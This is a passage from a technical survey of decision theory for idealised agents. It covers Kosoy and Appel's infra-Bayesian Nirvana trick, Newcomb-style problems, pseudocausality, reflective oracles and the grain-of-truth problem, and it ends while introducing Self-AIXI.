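If a wrong prediction gives zero reward, Murphy always picks the wrong prediction, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. An infinite penalty has the same effect, since both actions are then worth minus infinity. A penalty works if the agent plans for the best case instead of the worst, because it then assumes the predictor won't make a mistake. But such an agent would also be optimistic about everything else, and would bet on the odd-numbered bits.

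*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the posts in which Kosoy and Appel set out the theory in 2020, describes the general construction. For each policy ρ there is an environment e_ρ, in which the predictor behaves as if the agent's policy were ρ, and any departure from ρ leads to Nirvana. The value of a policy π is

min over ρ of U(π, e_ρ).

Suppose every wrong prediction either gives the agent some chance of Nirvana or leaves it no worse off than the right one. Then the minimum payoff over all predictions ρ is U(π, e_π), which is what the agent would get from a predictor that had read π, even though each e_ρ responds only to the history and the agent's actions.

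The agent never discovers that the infinite reward doesn't exist, because it never gets the chance to claim it when the predictor is accurate. But every policy must have at least one environment in which Nirvana is impossible. If the hypothesis contained only the prediction "one-box", two-boxing would look infinitely good, and the agent would two-box for a reward it never receives. Dennis's condition of unilateral consistency similarly requires that each policy have a world that fits it.

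### Why the policy must be deterministic

An agent that randomises can contradict any deterministic prediction. Suppose it one-boxes with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. It then reaches Nirvana with probability 1 − p if the environment predicts one-boxing, and with probability p if the environment predicts two-boxing. Nirvana's reward is infinite, so the expected value is infinite in both cases, even if p is one in a million. The agent would therefore prefer any randomised policy to one-boxing, although one-boxing actually earns more.

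*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* avoids this by allowing only deterministic policies. The other solution is to give the predictor the agent's random bits. If the agent one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails, and the predictor sees the coin, the prediction can be right whichever way the coin lands. The policy is then worth ½ × 1,000,000 + ½ × 1,000 = 500,500, so the agent prefers to always one-box.

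Allowing only deterministic policies hurts the agent in "guess the bit", where both such policies have a worst-case value of 0. To guarantee a value of one half, the agent's hypothesis must include a coin that the agent can see and Murphy can't. "Guess whatever the coin shows" is then a deterministic policy, and it wins half the time whichever bit Murphy picks. Kosoy treats randomised agents in general as having access to a hidden coin of this kind.

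Predictors that respond to the agent's probabilities, like those Bell and colleagues study, need a different test, because no single action can contradict a prediction of 70 per cent. Kosoy has sketched one for repeated play, in which an imaginary gambler bets on one-boxing in every round. If the predictor gives one-boxing probability q, the gambler wins 1/q − 1 when the agent one-boxes and loses 1 when it two-boxes, which is a fair bet if q is correct. The agent reaches Nirvana if the gambler's total winnings ever exceed a limit, such as 100.

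If the agent always one-boxes, Murphy can set q to one half in at most 100 rounds, because the gambler wins 1 each time. For any q, the chance of an empty box, 1 − q, is at most the gambler's winnings in that round. The expected total number of empty boxes is therefore at most 100, however many rounds the agent plays, which hardly matters in the long run.

### Keeping a plan after new evidence

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing before it chooses, whereas counterfactual mugging tests whether the agent keeps to its plan after learning the result of a coin toss. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

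Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,950 if the prediction is right. If the predictor expects a refusal, the agent contradicts it whenever the coin lands heads, so the expected value is infinite. A policy of refusing is worth 0 if the prediction is right and infinity otherwise. The worst case is therefore 499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent plans to pay. But once it has seen heads, it can no longer receive the million, and an agent that discarded the tails branch would compare −100 with 0 and refuse.

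Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching a weight λ and an offset b to each environment when the agent updates. The weight is the probability the environment assigned to what the agent has seen, and the offset is the expected value from the branches that did not happen. A policy's value in that environment is λ times its expected payoff from now on, plus b. After heads, λ is one half for both predictions, while b is 500,000 for a prediction of payment and 0 for a prediction of refusal.

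| After seeing heads | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × (−100) + 500,000 = 499,950 | ∞ | 499,950 |
| Refuse | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

The agent still pays. (A final rescaling of the values doesn't change the comparison.) Kosoy and Appel prove in general that an agent that updates in this way never disapproves of its earlier plan, and that its earlier self would approve of any improvement it finds later.

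Unlike a Bayesian update, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in the other branches. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* acknowledges that real agents don't know what they would have done in every situation that never arose, and treats the requirement that they know this as a theoretical ideal.

### Predictions that are never tested

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees that the box is full. An agent that would reliably do this finds 1,000,000 in the large box, while an agent that would take both finds it empty and leaves with 1,000.

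The Nirvana trick fails here if the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent would take only the large box if it were full, but the predictor expects it to take both. The predictor leaves the large box empty, so the agent never gets to prove it wrong. Murphy can choose this prediction safely, and the agent is guaranteed only 1,000. An agent that always takes both boxes has the same guarantee, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the better policy.

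The incentive returns if there is a small chance that the large box is full regardless of the prediction. The table shows the case where this chance is 1 per cent and the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

| Chance of a full box regardless | Choice at a full box | Predictor expects one-boxing there | Predictor expects two-boxing there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
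| 0 | Both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | One box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Both boxes | ∞ | 11,000 | 11,000 |

This is also where the reward has to be very large. If a contradiction paid only 1,000,000, an agent that one-boxes at a full box but is expected to two-box would get 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990. Two-boxing would get it 11,000, so it would take both boxes. Murphy prefers the right prediction for the one-boxer only if a contradiction pays more than 99,901,000, and this figure grows as the chance of a full box shrinks.

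The perfect predictor violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. If a hypothesis allows some distribution over histories for a policy π, and another policy π′ acts the same way as π in every history that has positive probability under that distribution, then the hypothesis must allow the distribution for π′ too. In transparent Newcomb, "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is a possible outcome for an agent that always takes both. An agent that one-boxes only when the box is full would also take both if it saw an empty box, so pseudocausality requires the same outcome to be possible for it. But a perfect predictor never shows this agent an empty box.

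Newcomb's original problem and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal. So is a version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty for an agent that would do this, the agent one-boxes and contradicts the prediction. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, perfect predictors cause no trouble when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, but they do when the agent has to give something up in a good situation so that it can arise. In the second case, a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the good situation.

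An agent that plans for the best case and fears an infinite penalty has the opposite weakness. It handles the ordinary transparent version but can fail in the version that depends on the empty box. There, it can always take both boxes and hope that the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing. The box would then be full, so nothing would expose the mistake.

Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality might serve as a standard of fairness. Under this standard, an environment may reward or punish the agent for what it would do in a situation only if that situation has some chance of arising. She told AXRP that she wasn't sure whether the standard is good enough. It rules out many extended environments, including the one that tests a copy of the agent on a history the agent could never produce.

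Agents can also create the necessary chance of a full box by exploring, which here means that a biased coin occasionally reverses the agent's intended action. The predictor knows when this will happen. Suppose the agent intends to one-box when it sees a full box, but the predictor expects it to intend to two-box. When the coin will reverse the action, the predictor expects the agent to end up one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent then sees the full box and intends to one-box, which contradicts the predicted intention even though the coin makes the agent take both boxes.

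Another solution keeps the predictor perfect but assigns some events an infinitesimal probability. Murphy then avoids an environment even if the chance of Nirvana is infinitesimal. Kosoy calls both solutions a little hacky and says infinitesimals complicate the mathematics considerably.

### Whether the infinite reward is artificial

Newcomb's problem already specifies the payoffs for a wrong prediction, and critics have objected that replacing them with infinity changes the problem. Kosoy replies that the infinite reward is part of the agent's model, and that an observer watching the agent play repeatedly would see it earn as much as possible. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent can model it as a perfect predictor followed by random noise. Errors from the noise have their real payoffs, and only a mistake in the underlying prediction leads to Nirvana.

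The infinite value also has a natural interpretation in later work by Kosoy and Appel, which allows empty sets of distributions to represent impossible events. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so an agent that plans for the worst case automatically gives infinite value to a contradiction.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses a related method, in which losses lie between 0 and 1 and probability disappears when the agent contradicts a prediction. The missing probability adds no loss in that round or later ones. This reward is finite, so it can be too weak in a single round of transparent Newcomb where a full box is rare. It becomes stronger over many rounds. If the chance of a full box is 1 per cent in each round, a predictor that keeps misjudging the one-boxer has a 63 per cent chance of being contradicted within 100 rounds.

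Other critics ask why the agent doesn't just cross out the cases in which the prediction is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same result as the Nirvana trick, and both methods assume that the predictor is accurate. In transparent Newcomb, the two methods differ. Crossing out every wrong prediction leaves 1,000,000 for the one-boxer and 1,000 for the two-boxer, which is the right comparison. But deciding what to cross out requires comparing the prediction with the agent's whole policy, including its response to a full box that it may never see. The Nirvana trick compares predictions only with actions the agent takes, which makes it weaker but allows the hypothesis to consist of ordinary environments.

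In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction, a reader asks whether the trick is just evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. The respondent agrees that this is so for Newcomb's problem but points to counterfactual mugging, where an evidential reasoner who has seen heads refuses to pay.

The two theories also disagree about XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or if there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the owner has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000),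 while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these two figures and refuses.

### What Kosoy and Appel prove

Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal policy exists among the deterministic ones for any hypothesis that meets their conditions. The agent must have finitely many actions and observations at each step, and changes to the policy in the distant future must have little effect on what happens now. The second condition allows a predictor that fills today's box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but rules out one that requires the agent to one-box forever.

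Without the second assumption, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor pays the agent 10 today if the agent will ever pay a fee of 1, and the agent discounts future costs. The agent can always do better by planning to pay later, but if it never pays, it doesn't get the 10.

Kosoy and Appel also show that any finite set of environments that read the policy can be turned into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with the same optimal policies, provided the environments respond to the policy continuously in this sense. If the set contains one environment, the agent picks the policy with the highest U(π, P(π)), as updateless decision theory recommends. That theory tells an agent to choose its whole policy in advance, taking into account how predictors will respond to it. The theorem covers perfect transparent Newcomb because the hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each policy directly,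 without using Nirvana. They also prove that hypotheses can be translated between this form and the one that uses Nirvana, with infinitesimal probabilities where the problem isn't pseudocausal.

These results assume that the agent already has the right hypothesis. To handle learning, Kosoy and Appel define regret separately for each hypothesis, as the best achievable worst-case value minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, has regret approaching zero on every hypothesis as γ approaches 1. If the left door locks the agent in forever without reward under one hypothesis, and the right door does so under another, an agent that must pick a door at once can't do well under both, so a collection containing such traps isn't learnable.

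Kosoy and Appel prove that if a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that gives each hypothesis a positive prior probability and maximises its prior expected value will learn it. This is because the prior-weighted sum of the agent's regrets can't exceed that of the policies that learn the collection, which approaches zero. Since no regret is negative, each of the agent's regrets must approach zero too. But a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/1,000 can have a regret 1,000 times the weighted sum, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

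Kosoy concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent that faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly, and has the right hypothesis in its prior, will eventually get the same payoff as an agent that follows updateless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, it does this by one-boxing. Unlike value-based learners, the infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies and starts with a hypothesis that specifies when the predictor would be wrong.

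### Requirements with a predicted policy inside

The same method can express many other performance requirements. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a designer wants the agent's expected utility in each world μ to reach at least f(μ) as γ approaches 1. If f(μ) is the best possible value minus some allowance, the requirement limits the agent's regret. If f(μ) is the value of a reference policy, the agent must do at least as well as that policy. To turn the requirement into a worst-case problem, the designer can add a bonus of 1 − f(μ) in each world. A policy then meets the requirement if its expected utility plus the bonus is at least 1 in every world.

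Kosoy points out that the Nirvana trick allows f to depend on the policy too. Murphy guesses the policy, the guess determines the bonus, and the agent goes to Nirvana if its actions contradict the guess. A designer can then require that a particular change to the policy would not improve it. For example, an agent that plays "guess the bit" repeatedly with the same hidden bit might have to do at least as well as it would by reversing all its guesses. It can meet this requirement in the long run by learning the bit. An agent that guesses only once can't be sure of meeting it.

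This method is also limited when f depends on what the policy would do after histories that never occur. Murphy's guesses about that behavior are never tested, so Murphy can choose whichever guess makes the requirement hardest to meet, even if it is wrong.

Kosoy acknowledges that a framework this general gives little guidance on how an agent should behave. Dennis's environment policies have the same weakness, because they can reproduce almost any ranking of policies. Kosoy treats the framework as a language for stating requirements, and sees the substantial work as proving which requirements an agent can learn to meet and how quickly.

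### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. It represents each set of distributions by its corner points, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. As a check, the researchers had the agent choose between two arms that pay out with fixed probabilities. With a single distribution in its set, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

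For Newcomb's problem, the program gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent compared a grid of policies, including randomised ones, and picked the best policy at each accuracy level, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. The predictor read the policy directly, so the agent didn't use the Nirvana trick and had nothing to learn. The test therefore confirms that the program calculates U(π, P(π)) correctly, but provides no evidence that such an agent can discover a predictor from experience.

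Another experiment used two arms whose chances of paying out could change unpredictably each round. The first arm's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the comparison depends on giving the Bayesian agents a poor prior.

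The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-looking arm could also subtract 1,000 from the agent's reward. The reported regrets imply that this happened in 1 per cent of pulls and that each run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms, but planned for the worse of the safe and risky possibilities.

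| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The largest possible regret in a safe world is 100 × 0.4 = 40, so a median of 39.6 means the agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 pulls. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't show the vanishing average regret that Kosoy and Appel's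 definition of learning requires.

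## How much computing power a perfect predictor needs

None of the constructions so far explains how a predictor could work out what an agent will do. If the predictor and the agent are both computer programs, the predictor can't be right about every agent, because some agents can run the predictor and then do something other than what it predicts.

### The agent that does the opposite

Suppose a program A reads the text of any other program, always finishes, and predicts whether that program will choose action 0 or action 1. Then there is a program R that runs A on R's own text and chooses the action A did not predict, so A is wrong about R. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that R can obtain its own text. A program like R can be written for any predictor of this kind, so every such predictor is wrong about some program.

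Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It has the same form as the proof that no program can decide whether any given program will halt. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies the argument to an agent that falsifies predictions about itself, and concludes that no algorithm can, in general, predict how agents behave.

An agent can end up in R's position just by seeking reward. In "guess the bit", an agent that can compute the hostile predictor's prediction earns a reward of 1 by making the other guess. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent that computes the prediction may take both boxes whatever the prediction is, so a prediction of two-boxing is correct.

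A predictor could instead simulate the agent. R would then run a simulation of itself, which would run another, and so on forever. This predictor is never wrong about R because it never gives an answer, so R never acts.

### Which policies a perfect predictor can cover

The diagonal argument doesn't rule out a perfect predictor for agents that are too weak to run that predictor. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* points out that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which differs on at least one input from every function that machines of that type compute.

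A designer can limit a requirement to policies weaker than the predictor. For example, suppose every permitted program finishes within a million steps. The predictor can run any of them to the end, which takes it somewhat more than a million steps. No permitted program can compute the prediction about itself by a faster method and still have time to do the opposite, because that would make a correct predictor wrong.

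Giving both the predictor and the agent more computing power doesn't make perfect prediction possible. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program will halt. A predictor with this device can predict all ordinary programs, but not all programs that have the same device. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a hierarchy in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own.

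Another option is to keep the prediction from the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that self-referential arguments don't rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she doesn't tell him the prediction. She can seal it in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. This keeps the prediction from Bob only if he can't repeat her calculation, so he must lack her program, her data or the time to run it.

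Transparent boxes reveal the prediction, so an agent can contradict it. Suppose the predictor fills the large box exactly when it expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes both boxes when the large one is full, and only the large one when it is empty, makes either prediction wrong. The version of transparent Newcomb in the previous section avoids this problem because the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is well defined even if the box turns out to be empty.

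Predicting probabilities doesn't by itself prevent contradictions. If a predictor gives a program the exact probability q that the program will output 1, the program can output 1 when q is at most one half and 0 otherwise, so the true probability never equals q. To avoid this, the predictor has to give less precise information when the probability is exactly at a threshold.

### Reflective oracles

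Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that does this. It answers questions about programs that can toss coins and may consult the same oracle. In the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a question consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and is reflective if it follows these rules:

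- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.
- In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds.

The probabilities are T's when it uses this same oracle. The oracle draws each random answer afresh, even if a program repeats the question.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle may give either answer only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. If T may run forever, the oracle may give either answer over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between.

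*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which Fallenstein and colleagues also used. For each program and input, the oracle must have a single cutoff, such as 0.4 in this example. It answers 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, and may randomise only at the cutoff. In effect, the oracle assigns an output to the cases in which the program never stops. A program can find the cutoff to within about a thousandth by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining range.

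Now consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, which has probability 1 − a. There are three cases:

1. If 1 − a is above one half, the oracle must always answer 1. Then a = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
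2. If 1 − a is below one half, the program outputs 0 with probability above one half, so the oracle must always answer 0. Then a = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − a is exactly one half, the oracle may randomise, and a = ½ is consistent.

So with any reflective oracle, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The program still contradicts every answer it gets, because the oracle correctly predicts only the probability of each output.

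The probability a that the oracle answers 1 depends on the program. Suppose a program asks this question twice, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², which must again be one half, so the oracle answers 1 about 71 per cent of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

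### Agents that consult the same oracle

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are ordinary programs that can read each other's source code, they cannot both find their best moves by running each other, because each would wait forever for the other to finish.

Fallenstein and colleagues replace the simulation with a question to the oracle. Let u₁ and u₀ be an agent's expected payoffs from actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They write a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the agent takes the action with that number. For example, if the second player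 chooses heads with probability 0.6, heads (action 1) is worth 0.6 to the first player and tails (action 0) is worth 0.4. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the first player chooses heads.

E may have to run the other agent's program, but that program only queries the oracle once and stops, so E doesn't loop endlessly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on these queries. In matching pennies, each player therefore chooses heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can randomise because both actions are equally good.

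These agents follow causal decision theory, so they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor consults the oracle about the player. Fallenstein and colleagues note that their condition resembles ratifiability.

Many reflective oracles exist, and the choice between them can decide which equilibrium the agents play. If a program outputs whatever the oracle answers about it, a reflective oracle could always answer 1, always answer 0, or toss a fair coin. When two separate players face the earlier payoffs of 2 for matching on a and 1 for matching on b, one oracle leads both to choose a, another leads both to choose b, and a third leads them to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it, but the players do not choose the oracle.

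### Approaching the oracle's answers

No program can replace a reflective oracle, even by estimating its answer probabilities to within one third. If a program could do this, a second program could use it to predict the oracle's answer about the second program itself, without consulting the oracle, and then do the opposite. The second program always stops and never randomises, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate within one third is enough to tell which, so the second program would always make the oracle's answer wrong, which is a contradiction.

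However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell at any point how close the current estimate is. Their program works in stages:

1. At stage k, it takes the first k questions from a list of all possible questions and considers answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k.
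2. It runs the programs in these questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that already breaks the oracle's rules.
3. It refines a surviving set at the next stage, and backtracks if every refinement fails.

Because a reflective oracle exists, some chain of refinements survives at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers, so the search eventually settles on one set for each stage. But this can take extremely long, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sets for just ten questions.

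This result also shows that a reflective oracle needn't be able to solve the halting problem. If the limit-computable oracle could solve it, a program using that oracle could compute the oracle's answers to any precision and then contradict the answer about itself.

Other reflective oracles are much more powerful. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle may assign any output probabilities to a program that never stops. It could therefore use its answers about such a program to store any infinite sequence of bits, even a table of which programs halt, with one input for each bit. So some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others aren't, but none is computable. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the 2016 construction to the stricter definition and to programs with more than two possible outputs.

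### The grain-of-truth problem

Reflective oracles also helped solve an older problem about agents that learn to predict each other. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and choose the policy they believe is best. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually use, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a "grain of truth".

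Large sets of policies that meet this condition are hard to find, because the best policy for a player who considers the whole set must belong to the set. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until a given round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, one of them is a best response. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

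More powerful agents have the same problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable, so it doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI. In games, assuming that the true environment is in the agent's prior can lead to a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant note that outside game theory this assumption is usually consistent, even if it is unrealistic.

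Leike and colleagues solve the problem by fixing one reflective oracle and letting every agent and environment use it. They assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a computable rule for discounting. Their argument has four steps:

1. List every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each program defines an environment by giving the odds of the next observation and reward. Where a program might never stop, the oracle supplies the missing odds.
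2. Give each environment a positive prior probability. A program with the oracle can compute the resulting mixture, so the mixture is also on the list.
3. For any environment on the list, a program can estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes, because distant rewards count for less and less. It then uses the oracle to choose between the actions.
4. The best policy under the prior is therefore computable with the oracle, and so is an environment that contains other agents with such policies.

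The permitted policies are thus all those a program can compute with the oracle, including every computable policy, randomised or not. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), emphasises that a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents.

Randomisation matters here too. Every environment on the list has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that programs with the oracle typically can't compute it. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program can refine its estimates forever without detecting the tie. The oracle answers at once, but its answer may be random.

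### Why a grain of truth may not be enough

An agent can have the true environment in its prior and still never learn to act well in it. A Bayes-optimal agent, which chooses the best policy under its current beliefs, avoids any action that it thinks might cause a permanent loss, so it never finds out if that belief is wrong.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Each could win every round by adapting to the other. But each agent's prior assigns a very high probability to any departure from its current policy ending all rewards forever. So both keep their policies and never reach an equilibrium.

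Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making the agent explore. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows an optimal policy for that environment until the remaining discount weight has fallen to a small fraction of its value at the time of the draw. It then draws again. The fraction shrinks over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1 per cent, the agent follows each policy for 44 steps.

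If all agents use Thompson sampling over the listed environments, then for every ε above zero, the probability that any given agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents don't initially know that other agents exist. Because some reflective oracle is limit-computable, the agents' policies can be limit-computable too.

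The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent that has locked itself in a room without rewards counts as acting optimally from then on. The agents also don't generally learn how others would respond after histories that never occur. By contrast, Leike and colleagues show that if the agents know the environment and one another's policies from the start, there are policies that are best responses to each other after every history.

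### Bayesian players in a known game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply directly to repeated games with known payoffs, without Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper hadn't proved this or constructed the required set of policies, and they supply both the proof and the set. They also drop the 2016 paper's condition that the players know the others are Bayesian.

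The construction uses a mixed policy ζ that is computable with the oracle. For each permitted policy π, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. If each player starts by expecting the others to follow ζ and responds optimally, play almost surely comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads about half the time.

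This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility results. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no set of policies can have four properties together, one of which is "purity". Purity requires every randomised policy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, whose actions it always takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their set lacks this property. In round t, their example policy queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list and does the opposite of what that program is likely to do. Every deterministic program on the list therefore takes, in some round, an action that the example policy never takes in that round.

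Another difficulty, raised by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that a rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly the same value, and small random changes to the payoffs would almost surely remove such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can create exact ties through how it treats programs that never stop, because those programs are part of the players' beliefs. The reply is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't cover payoffs drawn from a continuous range, because such payoffs are almost never computable.

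### A shared oracle and unlimited time

All these results require every agent to consult the same oracle. In the game where both players want to choose the same action, both earn nothing if one player's oracle leads to a and the other's leads to b. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate players. They consider it more reasonable for an agent that models itself, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture.

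Demski and Garrabrant add that these agents need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. In *World-models containing self-models*, an online discussion, one participant points out that an agent with a reflective oracle can see a smarter agent's action probabilities directly, and that there is no obvious substitute for the oracle when computing time is limited. An agent that tests every hypothesis of up to l bits by running each for time t needs about 2^l · t in total, but a hypothesis that describes the agent must finish its prediction within t. With 20 bits and one second per hypothesis, the agent runs for about 12 days, and the hypothesis must predict what the agent will do in one second of computing time.

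## Agents that predict their own actions

In the constructions so far, the predictor is part of the environment or exists only to state a requirement. An agent can also have its own predictor, which forecasts its later actions. The agent then takes whichever action is best if those forecasts are right, so its policy depends on its beliefs about that same policy.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts its environment but not itself. It starts with a prior weight w(ν) for every computable environment ν, with more weight on environments that have short programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history h, AIXI expects action a to bring percept e (an observation with its reward) with probability

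ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all environments ν.

AIXI then plans by calculating how much discounted reward each action would bring if AIXI also chose optimally at every later step, and takes the action that would bring the most. This requires searching every possible future, and repeating the search after each percept.

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaces most of this search with self-prediction. It keeps the environment mixture ξ and adds a mixture over policies:

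ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), summed over a class of policies π.

After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight ω of each policy π by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than ζ did. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and then acts as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a).

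The agent optimises only its current action, but its history accumulates actions chosen this way. As ζ learns to predict them, its forecasts of the agent's later behaviour begin to reflect the same optimisation. Choosing the best current action then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and to planning three steps ahead once ζ has learned to predict the two-step choices. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, similarly trains a network to predict the moves that its search finds.

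Catt and colleagues also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents. The self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### A two-step example

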